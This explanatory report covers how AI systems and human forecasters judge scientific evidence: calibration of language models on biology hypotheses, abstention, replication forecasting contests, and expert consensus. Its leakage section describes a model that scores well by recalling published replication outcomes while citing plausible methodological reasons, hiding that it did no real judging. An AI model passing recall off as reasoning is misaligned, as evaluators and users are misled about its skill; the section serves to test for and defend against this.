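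The hypothesis in one problem is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, increases the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells called SNU-1. Two of the six results concern the same drug and gene in other cells. The drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. The other four results are less relevant. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, but a sensible reader of this evidence would have stayed close to the starting probability.

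The researchers chose the problems so that the hidden result supported the hypothesis half the time in each field. The main test had 6,000 problems, each with 2 to 16 results. In a smaller test of 768 problems, the models first gave a probability with no evidence, then received the results one at a time.

The table shows the main scores, averaged over the three fields. Qwen3 is an openly available model, and Ibis0 is Igoe and colleagues' name for the versions of it they trained.

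| Model | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.70 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.73 |
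| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.82 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking the hypotheses, but their Brier scores were worse than those of a forecaster who always says 50%. Their stated probabilities were generally too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. That term can mislead, because a model that gives 10% to hypotheses that the hidden experiment supports half the time is too sure that they are wrong.

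The test's artificial 50/50 balance may explain part of the problem. In the original data, about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells depend on the gene in about 10% of the DepMap measurements. A model that starts from 10% instead of 50% has odds nine times too low, so it might estimate 25% when the right answer is 75%. This would fit Claude Opus 5's best result, a Brier score of 0.202 on the GWAS Catalog, which consists mostly of positive findings. But instructing the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the wrong starting point can't be the whole explanation.

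Rescaling removed most of the deficit. The researchers fitted the correction on half the test problems in each field and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. This lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 and left its AUC almost unchanged. So the model's answers were useful for judging which hypotheses were more likely, but its original percentages would have misled a user who took them literally.

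The researchers trained a much simpler program on only the numbers in the drug data, without the names of the genes, drugs or cells. It scored 0.221 on that field, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.338 before rescaling and 0.223 after. Any knowledge of biology the model had gave it no visible advantage over the simpler program.

### What training improved and what transferred

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3 on 96,000 problems. Two write out a probability, one immediately and the other after reasoning, and their reward was based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing text. It was trained with a different strictly proper score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

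All three beat a forecaster that always answers 50% in every field. The classifier had the best Brier score and AUC, but the other two were better calibrated. Reasoning before answering helped the untrained Qwen3 and slightly hurt the trained version, although it gives readers an explanation to inspect.

The researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third to see whether the skill would carry over to an unfamiliar field.

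| Field left out of training | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two fields | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

These are Brier scores. Training on other fields always helped, but the classifier beat the 50% forecaster in only one unfamiliar field. The researchers split the score into calibration and the ability to tell hypotheses apart. In new fields, the classifier kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling hypotheses apart.

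Even the better scale may partly reflect how the test was designed. All three fields had the same 50% base rate, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could improve in a new field just by moving its answers towards 50%. In a field where only 10% of hypotheses are supported, doing so would make its estimates worse. A fairer test would use a new field with a different base rate.

Some of the classifier's apparent skill was also there before it saw any evidence. On genetic associations, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% with no results, and seeing 16 results added only 5 percentage points. Neighbouring genetic variants are often inherited together, so training on one variant can reveal the answer for another. The hidden result for 53% of the test problems in this field had also appeared somewhere in the training evidence. Removing those problems hardly changed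 the averages, and models that had never seen the training data also did better on them, so memorisation explains little of the improvement. Still, the classifier's good score on genetic associations is a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence. Its performance on the genes that cancer cells need is a better sign, because it started near 50% and gained 18 points from the evidence.

The researchers also used the trained classifier to choose which experiment's result to reveal next. A program estimated how much each result would reduce the classifier's uncertainty, and its first choice reduced that uncertainty about 2.5 times as much as the best frontier model's choice did. This comparison favours the program because the same classifier measured the reduction. The program was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 at moving the probability towards the correct answer.

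### How much each result should count

Dividing a model's odds after it sees a result by its odds before gives the likelihood ratio the model has in effect used. If its probability rises from 20% to 50%, its odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the ratio is 4. Igoe and colleagues report these changes in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans.

A reader can use the same conversion to check a model's verdict on the breathing study. Suppose the model gives the claim a probability of 10% after reading only the hypothesis and 60% after reading the result. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. Under the rule of Sellke and colleagues, a result with p = 0.04 can raise the odds by a factor of at most about 2.9. The model's update is therefore far too large, unless the paper contains other strong evidence.

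Igoe and colleagues found this kind of overreaction in every model, although the evidence was weak for one version of Ibis0. They compared cases where a model started from similar probabilities, and checked whether larger changes in the odds went with correspondingly larger differences in outcomes. For the untrained Qwen3 answering at once, the outcomes justified only 13% of the change in log-odds, so a move from 20% to 50% should have stopped at about 23%. For the Ibis0 version that answers at once, they justified 89%, so the same move should have stopped at about 46%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two.

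The method probably exaggerates the problem for models that write their answers as text. Their figures vary slightly between attempts, and the calculation counts this random variation as a reaction to the new result. The classifier has no such randomness, yet the outcomes justified only 41% of its changes. It had the best overall score in the study and still gave single results too much weight.

A model can overreact to evidence and still state probabilities that are too low if its starting probability was too low. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to each hypothesis in a group, and half of them will be supported. A favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2, but the model uses 4 and moves to 31%. Starting at 50% and using the correct ratio would give 67%.

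The order of the results should not affect the odds, but it sometimes did. The researchers placed the same strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or last among ten results. For the classifier, putting it first raised the odds by a factor of about 1.26 compared with the later positions, enough to turn 50% into 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Claude Opus 5 reacted slightly less to the result when it came first, by a factor of about 1.06, too small to matter for most purposes.

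Another test paired a supporting result with an invented result of equal size in the opposite direction. If the two are independent, the ratio for the pair should equal the product of their separate ratios. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio for the pair differed from that product by a factor of 1.06, Claude Opus 5's by 1.4, the classifier's by 2.6, and the untrained Qwen3's, when it answered immediately, by 5.7. Real results on the same drug and gene may not be independent, so a small difference isn't necessarily a mistake.

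Models also weighed the evidence differently from biologists, who had ranked the types of evidence by relevance before the test. Judged by that ranking, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight in the drug data to a general summary of a drug's effects and too little to specific measurements of the gene in question. On genetic associations, every model gave too much weight to evidence that the same variant affects other traits. The biologists' ranking could be wrong, but if it is right, all the models made the same error, and a vote among them would not have exposed it.

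### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to give a verdict when the evidence is too weak. Researchers evaluate such a system by its coverage, the share of claims it judges, and its risk, the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a system judges 100 claims and gets 30 wrong. If it judges only the 50 it is most confident about and gets 5 wrong, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and risk falls from 30% to 10%.

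*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested this approach with six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. The system works in four steps.

1. A language model breaks the claim into conditions that must hold and marks the critical ones. For the breathing study, these might include that the breathing group remembered more and that the exercise caused the difference.
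2. A separate, smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and estimates how strongly the sentence supports or contradicts it.
3. Fixed rules combine the results. The system rejects a claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise it reports that there is not enough information.
4. The system calculates a confidence score and withholds its answer if the score is below a chosen threshold.

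The six models differed only modestly in accuracy when they had to answer everything. Withholding the least confident answers, while still answering a moderate share, substantially reduced the error rate in a similar pattern across the models. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that knowing when the evidence is sufficient matters more than choosing the best model.

The right threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.2 for declining to give one, a system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The breathing claim has a 24% probability of being true, so the verdict "false" would have a 76% chance of being right, and the system should decline. Abdaljalil and colleagues set no penalty for declining, which would make it best never to answer, so a low error rate means little unless the coverage is reported with it.

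A system can choose its 50 most confident answers with good discrimination alone, but it needs calibrated probabilities to apply an 80% threshold. Claude Opus 5's raw figures in EDB-Bio ranked the hypotheses fairly well but would have been a poor basis for such a threshold.

Abdaljalil and colleagues' confidence score depends only on the critical condition with the clearest evidence for or against it. For yes-or-no questions, their rules also allow a "yes" if the evidence supports one critical condition and contradicts none. The breathing paper clearly states that the breathing group remembered more, so the system could confidently answer "yes" even if nothing in the paper showed that the exercise was the cause. A safer score would depend on the critical condition with the weakest support.

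## How well AI predicts which findings replicate

Nobody can tell whether a 24% estimate for the breathing study was sensible until someone repeats the study, so replication forecasts are the most direct test of an AI system's judgement. The system states a probability for each of many claims, other researchers collect new data, and the system is scored on how well its probabilities match the outcomes.

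A probability that a claim is true is not yet a forecast, because the outcome also depends on the size of the new study:

chance of replicating = P(true) × power + P(false) × 0.025

The 0.025 is the chance that an exercise with no effect gives a significant result in the expected direction. Suppose the breathing claim has a 24% chance of being true, and the true difference, if there is one, is 0.32. A replication with 545 people, the median in SCORE, would succeed about 25% of the time. One with 20 people per group would succeed about 6% of the time, so a forecaster needs to know the replication plan as well as the original paper.

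### Programs that learned from the wording of papers

*The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019) described a program built from 96 studies that researchers had tried to replicate and tested on 317 others. It predicted replication better than the studies' statistics or individual reviewers did. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi later trained a program on the text of 388 studies with known replication results and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. The program turned each paper's words into numbers and learned which patterns were more common in papers that had replicated.

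The program's AUC of 0.74 looked promising. Its predictions also correlated with the original p-values (−0.42) and sample sizes (0.31), although the researchers had removed those numbers from the training text. They took this as a sign that the program had picked up something about the strength of the evidence. But when Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt it, 75 of 220 measures of language also correlated significantly with the predictions, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Only five remained significant after correcting for the number of measures tested, so it is unclear which habits of writing mattered most.

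The psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues objected in a letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, a commentary by some of the letter's authors, explains that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the 388 training papers. Youyou and colleagues had suggested using the program on studies that are hard to repeat, such as those lasting several years, but these probably resemble the training papers even less.

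In the program's defence, its developers had trained it on one subfield and tested it on another. The critics replied that all the training papers came from prestigious journals and that someone had thought each of them worth replicating. The critics seem right, because testing the program within the 388 papers can't show how well it does on ordinary ones.

A study's wording carries some information about whether it will replicate. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) used 299 replications, 42% of which had succeeded. A model that used only the study's wording had an AUC of 0.70, the same as a model that used facts about the paper, its authors, its statistics and the replication. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.72, and the combined model did better in about 70% of random splits of the data, so the gain was small and inconsistent.

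Studies that replicated tended to be described in detailed, complex and confident language, while descriptions of the others were vaguer and more upbeat. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that the wording reflects the researchers' hunches about whether their results are true. If so, a program that makes predictions from writing style relies on the researchers' judgment, even though it uses no reviews or expert opinions.

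### What SCORE found about people and machines

SCORE collected forecasts from people on a much larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports the results of two projects that assessed 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered paid surveys and traded contracts tied to replication outcomes. If a contract pays $1 when a claim replicates and nothing otherwise, a price of 70 cents amounts to a forecast of 70%. In repliCATS, groups held structured discussions of each claim, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically.

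Both projects had a median AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets classified 73% of claims correctly and repliCATS 68%. An announcement by the Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these match the top of each project's range. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts. With so few, the difference between 73% and 68% is about two claims, and the AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.16 either way.

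Experts do not always predict replication well. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 28 classic psychology studies. The markets implied that 70% would replicate, but only 57% did. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43. The average survey answer correlated at 0.26, which could be due to chance.

The automated systems in SCORE did worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that used methods such as markets of artificial traders, statistical models of a paper's features, and maps of its arguments. The systems' scores modestly resembled the experts' ratings but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

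This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because the teams had few replication outcomes to learn from and so built the systems to predict the experts' ratings. An imitation of the experts loses some of their skill. Suppose the experts' AUC is 0.76 and a machine's scores correlate with theirs at 0.5. If the machine copies their good and bad judgements equally well, its AUC will be only about 0.63, which a few dozen replications cannot reliably distinguish from chance. SCORE also began in 2019, and these systems predate current language models.

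### Three rounds of a public competition

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to predict replication outcomes with any automated method. Each team received about 300 past outcomes for training and then a set of new claims. For each claim they got the sentence reporting the result, details of the article and, where available, an effect size and p-value. They could also read the full papers. One claim was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. The original paper reported only that p was below 0.05, but the Center supplied the exact value, 0.006.

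Teams could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and the table counts each team's best.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth against bottom-rated fifth | 4 points apart | 78% against 33% | 61% against 29% |

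In round 1, every team would have done better by giving every claim a 50% chance of replicating. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the Center's preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53 for that round. In round 2, the median AUC rose to 0.66 and median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. According to the preprint, the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on the comparison.

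The replication rates show that a rating is useful but modest evidence of whether a claim will replicate. In round 2, a rating in the top fifth multiplied the odds of replication by about 2.9, and one in the bottom fifth divided them by about 2.5. In round 3, the factors were about 1.8 and 2.1. These estimates are uncertain, especially in round 3, because all the teams rated the same 41 claims and each fifth contained only about eight.

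The Center for Open Science wants models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research. That may be hard even for a very good judge. A typical SCORE replication detects a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the true correlation would expect a score of 0.23 on such claims. Replication results are easier to predict for large effects and false claims, so the best possible average depends on the mix of claims.

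### Why calibration slipped in round 3

A Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the overall replication rate. It was between 0.247 and 0.249 in all three rounds, so the task did not become harder in that sense. Resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, fell a little in round 3. The Center for Open Science thinks calibration mattered more. The claims rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted.

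The lower replication rate may be part of the reason. The teams had seen rates of 52% and 55% in the first two rounds and may have expected something similar. But if every forecast is 10 percentage points too high, the Brier score rises by only 0.01, which would move a team from 0.245 to 0.255 but wouldn't explain the very poor scores that some teams got. Overconfidence about particular claims raises the score more. If a team gives 95% to a group of claims and 60% of them replicate, the overconfidence adds about 0.12 to the Brier score for that group.

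Round 3 also drew its claims from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, while the first two rounds used SCORE outcomes. The teams kept most of their ability to tell claims that replicate from those that don't, but they lost calibration. Igoe and colleagues saw the reverse when they moved a trained model to a new field. The base rate changed between the rounds but not between the fields in their study, which may explain some of the difference.

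Chance may also explain some of it. Even if the true replication rate were 55%, a set of 41 claims would produce 19 or fewer successful replications about one time in six.

It is not yet clear which methods worked best. The rules on the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* page require each team to publish a detailed description of its methods when the competition ends. The Center's reports on the rounds give scores but don't describe the winning methods, and the Center has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026. The improvement in round 2 followed the release of 132 new outcomes for training, but seven teams were also new, so the extra data may not fully explain it.

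The reports also don't show how much the AI added to the p-values that every team received. Beating a constant forecast of 50% is easy. Vu and Faridani's formula, which needs only the test statistics, would be a harder test, because a system that can't beat it hasn't shown any skill in judging methods.

### Markets with human and AI traders

People and machines might do better together if they make different mistakes. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues tested this in April 2023 with 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). The outcomes had not yet been published, so nobody could look them up.

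The AI traders, which were not language models, compared papers using 41 features that a program had extracted, such as each paper's statistics, authors, journal and funding. Each trader was based on one of 402 studies with known replication outcomes. If that study had replicated, the trader bought "will replicate" contracts for new papers with similar features. Otherwise, it bought "will not replicate" contracts for them. During training, traders that made money produced slightly altered copies of themselves, and the others dropped out. In the live markets, 97 researchers traded alongside the AI traders for 12 hours at a time, with $25 for each claim.

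Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or outperformed the AI-only markets. They measured the average absolute gap between price and outcome, a score that rewards exaggerated confidence. Brier scores, which square the gap, can also be calculated from the published prices. In the table, a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the claim will replicate.

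| | AI traders only | People and AI | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 claims: correct predictions | 17 | 16 | no market |
| All 30 claims: Brier score | 0.249 | 0.246 | no market |
| 15 claims with all three markets: correct predictions | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 15 claims with all three markets: Brier score | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

Of the 30 claims, 17 replicated. Someone who knew that share and gave every claim a 57% chance of replicating would have scored 0.246, the same as the mixed markets. The people-only markets did slightly better on the 15 claims they covered, but a difference of one or two claims means little.

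The AI-only markets predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at prices between 61 and 76 cents. In a public review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such a market behaves like a constant guess, so outperforming it proves little. They also criticise the lack of margins of error for comparisons based on five claims per field. Claims that replicated did tend to have slightly higher prices, with an AUC of about 0.62 for the AI-only markets and 0.65 for the mixed ones, but with 30 claims neither figure is clearly better than chance.

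Mixing human and AI traders can go wrong. People trading without AI gave one psychology claim a 17% chance of replicating, AI traders gave it 71%, and the mixed market gave it 57%. The claim did not replicate. Combining two forecasters helps only if the one who knows more about the claim gets more weight.

### How leakage produces a good score

Leakage lets a system score well without judging anything. Suppose a journal published the breathing study in 2015.

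1. In 2019, another laboratory repeats the study with 500 people and finds no effect.
2. Articles, lecture notes and online discussions mention the failure.
3. A developer collects text from the web, including some of these pages, and trains a language model on it.
4. In 2026, a tester gives the model the 2015 paper and asks how likely the finding is to replicate.
5. The model answers 10% and points to the small sample and the hand-marked test. Both criticisms are sound, but the 10% comes from the pages about the failure.

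Nothing in the answer reveals that the model would have given 60% to an identical paper with no such history.

Remembering a small share of the outcomes is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no ability to judge research remembers the outcomes of 30 claims out of 100. If it assigns 95% probability to each of those outcomes and 50% to the other 70 claims, its Brier score would be 0.176, below the Center's target of 0.20. If it guessed at random on those 70 claims, its accuracy would be about 65%, slightly above the median in round 2. It would need to remember only about one outcome in five to get a Brier score below 0.20.

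Search can also leak the answers. A tester may tell a system to use only pages from before the replication, but dates on the web are unreliable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests on general forecasting questions, describes one test in which confusion about cutoff dates and wrong dates in Google's index could have exposed the answers. In another, the researchers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. At that rate, a system that reads 20 results per question would see a leak on about 28% of questions if the leaks were spread randomly across results.

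Test answers can also leak into simple programs. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers used by Youyou and colleagues. If one copy of a paper is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the program has already been trained on the answer. Background information can also leak the answer if it was collected after the replication. Herzenstein and colleagues included each paper's Google Scholar citation count, and a count taken after a well-known failed replication may partly reflect that failure.

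Leakage may also have misled teams in the first round of the challenge, although the Center does not report that it did. The training outcomes came from published replications, which may already have been in a language model's training data. A team that tuned its method on them could have scored very well on those outcomes but poorly on the unpublished claims. The outcomes released before round 2 would have been a more reliable guide, because few models could have been trained on them.

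### Remedies for leakage

**Unpublished outcomes.** One safe method is to collect forecasts before anyone outside the replication team knows the result. The first two rounds of the challenge did this, since their deadlines fell before SCORE published its results in April 2026. Collecting forecasts before the replication begins is even safer. Metaculus' *Transparent Replications* describes a project that randomly selects new psychology papers from prestigious journals and repeats their studies, while members of the forecasting site predict the results. Random selection also partly answers the critics' complaint about unusual papers.

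Each set of replication outcomes allows only one clean test. Chocolate Lobster and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the 2023 markets cleanly now that the SCORE results are public. Even when outcomes are hidden, a paper's reputation could influence a model's predictions, because its training data may include years of criticism of the theories behind SCORE's papers.

A tester can use papers published after the model's training data ends. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) added such a check to a test of re-analysis, using papers published after its models' August 2025 cutoff. This is harder for replication forecasts because new papers rarely have replications yet. A model may also have seen a new paper's contents in an earlier preprint.

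A tester can disguise papers so that the model is less likely to recognise them. The tester removes names, rewrites the title and abstract as Howell and colleagues did, and changes details that don't affect the science. The tester then asks the model to identify each paper and excludes any it recognises. The model may still recognise a famous experiment from its design, which the tester can't hide because the model needs it to judge the finding.

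**Models trained only on older text.** A developer could train a language model only on text from before the first replication, so that it couldn't have read the outcome. The model would have less text to learn from, and later web pages with wrong dates could still end up in the training data. Herzenstein and colleagues did something similar with a much simpler program, which they trained on papers from before 2012 and tested on 63 later ones. Adding the wording of the study raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.82. This suggests that the signals in the wording persist over time, though 63 papers are too few for a precise estimate. They also split the data by the dates of the papers, so the replications in the two groups may overlap in time.

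*ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers, checked for memorization by making models guess the answers without tools for running code. They recalled or guessed under 9% of the answers, though the developers warn that this is not a strict upper limit. A replication test could check for memorization in a similar way by giving the model only a paper's title and authors. If the resulting forecasts are as good as those based on the full paper, reading the methods did not improve them.

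### How to tell reasoning from recall and feature-matching

Even a forecast that passes every safeguard against leakage may rely on surface features. The AI traders in the hybrid markets had no information about the outcomes, but they still based their trades on a paper's resemblance to other papers.

A tester can learn more by changing the paper. Suppose a model gives the breathing study a 25% chance of replicating. In a second version, the groups have 200 people each and the difference is still 0.67, so p falls below one in a billion and the forecast should rise sharply. In a third, only the wording changes, to longer and more confident sentences, and the forecast should hardly move. In a fourth, the paper is unchanged but the replication will have 20 people per group instead of several hundred, so the forecast should fall. A model that matches features may change its forecast sharply for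 the third version and not at all for the second and fourth.

Comparing similar papers also helps. If a system can tell which claims replicated among those from the same journal with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, neither the journal nor the p-value can explain much of its skill. This comparison needs a large set of replications, because few claims will match so closely.

Another way to predict replication is to have language models simulate a study's participants. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models answer the questions from 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated, and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best F1 score was 77%, from Mistral 7B, a small model. If the score treats successful replication as the positive result, answering "replicates" every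 time would have scored 78%. A model might also reproduce an effect because it has read about it, so this method doesn't avoid leakage.

The most demanding test asks a model to predict which change to a study will make the effect disappear. Suppose a model tentatively attributes the difference in the breathing study to livelier instructions. One laboratory could repeat the study with the original instructions, and another could play the same recording to both groups. If the model is right, the first replication will succeed and the second will fail. A system that judges the paper by its reputation, journal or style has no reason to give the two replications different probabilities. One correct prediction could be luck, but regularly predicting such differences before anyone collected the data would show that a system can identify why findings hold or fail.

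## When the judgement conflicts with a meta-analysis or expert consensus

Suppose a meta-analysis pools ten studies of the breathing exercise, each with 20 people per group and a significant result. The average difference is 0.85 standard deviations, give or take 0.2, and textbooks now teach that the exercise improves memory. An AI system that has worked through the original paper may still give the claim a 24% chance of being true. Whether it should revise that estimate depends largely on where the ten results came from.

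### How ten studies can agree on a wrong answer

A meta-analysis averages the effects from separate studies, giving larger studies more weight. Averaging cancels chance errors that point in different directions, but not an error that pushes every study the same way. If journals publish only significant results, every small study in the average is likely to overstate the effect.

Ten successes out of ten are suspicious in themselves. If the exercise improves memory by half a standard deviation, each study has about a 35% chance of reaching significance. The chance that all ten would is 0.35^10, or about 3 in 100,000. We would expect three or four successes. If the exercise does nothing, ten out of ten is even less likely. So whether or not the exercise works, somebody probably left failed studies unpublished or adjusted the analyses until they produced a significant result.

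Selection on this scale also makes the average almost useless for deciding whether the exercise works. The table covers the case where researchers analyse every study honestly but publish only significant results in favour of the exercise.

| True difference | Average of the ten published results | Studies needed to get ten such results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | about 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | about 110 |
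| 0 | 0.76 | about 400 |

All three averages fall within a margin of error of 0.2, so a reader who sees 0.85 can't tell which row is right. The last column is weaker evidence for a real effect than it seems. Nobody would run 400 studies of a breathing exercise to publish ten, but if researchers also turned a fifth of their negative results into positive ones (the bias term u in Ioannidis's formula), a useless exercise would need only about 42 studies.

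In 2007, Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed a general test for an excess of significant results. The test needs an estimate of the studies' power, and taking that estimate from the meta-analysis can hide the excess. If the true difference were 0.85, each study would have power of about 0.75, and all ten would be significant about 5% of the time. A system should repeat the calculation with other estimates of the effect, such as those from the largest study or a preregistered one (a study whose plan the researchers filed before collecting data).

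The exact p-values can help to distinguish a real effect from none. With honest analyses, about half of the significant p-values fall below 0.025 if the exercise does nothing, compared with about 70% if the true difference is 0.5. In ten studies that is five against seven, which is too small a difference to settle the question, but in a hundred studies the difference would be clear.

### Meta-analyses compared with large replications

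Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, measured how far meta-analyses can go wrong by comparing 15 psychology meta-analyses with large preregistered replications on the same topics, each run by a group of laboratories. Such projects report every laboratory's result, so publication bias can't inflate the average.

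The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average. Kvarven and colleagues also tried three statistical methods for correcting meta-analyses for bias, but none helped much.

A meta-analytic effect of 0.6 in a similar field could therefore reflect a true effect of about 0.2. But dividing every meta-analytic effect by three would be a mistake. Laboratories tend to organise large replications of effects that somebody already doubts, so meta-analyses of these 15 topics may overestimate effects more than most do. A replication also usually tests one version of an effect, while a meta-analysis averages over many, some of which may work better than others. Researchers who later re-analysed the 15 pairs concluded that the meta-analyses were still informative about the replication results, so an AI system that ignored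 meta-analyses would lose useful evidence.

### Ego depletion

According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In a well-known experiment from 1998, Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students who had to eat the radishes and resist the cookies later spent about 8 minutes on an unsolvable puzzle before giving up, compared with about 19 minutes for those who could eat the chocolate.

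In 2010, Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of ego depletion from 83 studies and found an average effect size of 0.62. An AI system that deferred to this meta-analysis, the best summary available at the time, would have been very confident that the effect was real and fairly large.

In 2014, Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same set of tests without running a new experiment. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, as happens when small studies get published only if they find large effects. The studies also had more significant results than their statistical power could explain. After Carter and McCullough corrected for these patterns, the effect could have been zero.

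Two years later, 23 laboratories tested the effect together on 2,141 people and found a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15).

Baumeister and Vohs objected that the computer task in this replication did not properly tax self-control. Specialists often know which procedures work, so the objection deserved a test. Vohs then led a project in which 36 laboratories used two other procedures with 3,531 people and found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06. A third project, by Dang and colleagues in 12 laboratories, found a significant effect of only 0.10. The effect may exist, as the 2010 consensus held, but it seems to be about a sixth of the size estimated then.

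The ego depletion case shows that reasoning from published numbers can be right when a consensus is wrong. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, since it became a famous example because the critics turned out to be right.

### The case for deferring

Specialists know much that never appears in their papers. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and reported in 1974 that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. A memory researcher may know that a certain word list is too easy, or that two colleagues tried a breathing exercise and gave up without publishing anything. An AI system that reads only the paper can't know either fact.

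The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) that people who weigh the arguments on a controversial question for themselves are usually less likely to find the truth than people who accept the experts' view. The experts have studied the question for years, know more of the evidence and have already heard the obvious objections. If examining the arguments reliably led to the truth, the experts should already have found it.

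Huemer's argument is strongest when a question requires wide knowledge of a field. It is weakest when anyone can check the answer, as with the p-value for t(38) = 2.05, which a memory researcher's 20 years of experience do not change. Experts' careers may also depend on a theory, and then knowing more about it may not make them more willing to give it up.

Brilliant people have a poor record when they judge fields outside their own. Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing" describes the problem. An expert in one field judges another without some of the evidence or skills that field requires, and therefore does not notice what is missing. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted high doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. A language model that is good at statistics but has never worked in a laboratory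 is in a trespasser's position in almost every science.

How often a system is right when it disagrees with the consensus depends partly on how often the consensus is wrong. Suppose a system rejects half of all false claims and 10% of true ones. Only 21% of its rejections will be right in a field where 95% of accepted claims are true, compared with 77% in a field where 60% are true. The system should therefore be much slower to disagree with chemistry textbooks than with a literature of small psychology experiments.

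### Fisher on smoking and lung cancer

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. They then followed British doctors, and by 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per thousand among the non-smokers and 1.66 per thousand among the heaviest smokers.

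R. A. Fisher, who had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment, was not convinced. He set out his objections in letters and articles in 1957 and 1958.

- Nobody had assigned people to smoke at random, so smokers might differ from non-smokers in other ways.
- The early stages of cancer might cause an irritation that people relieved by smoking.
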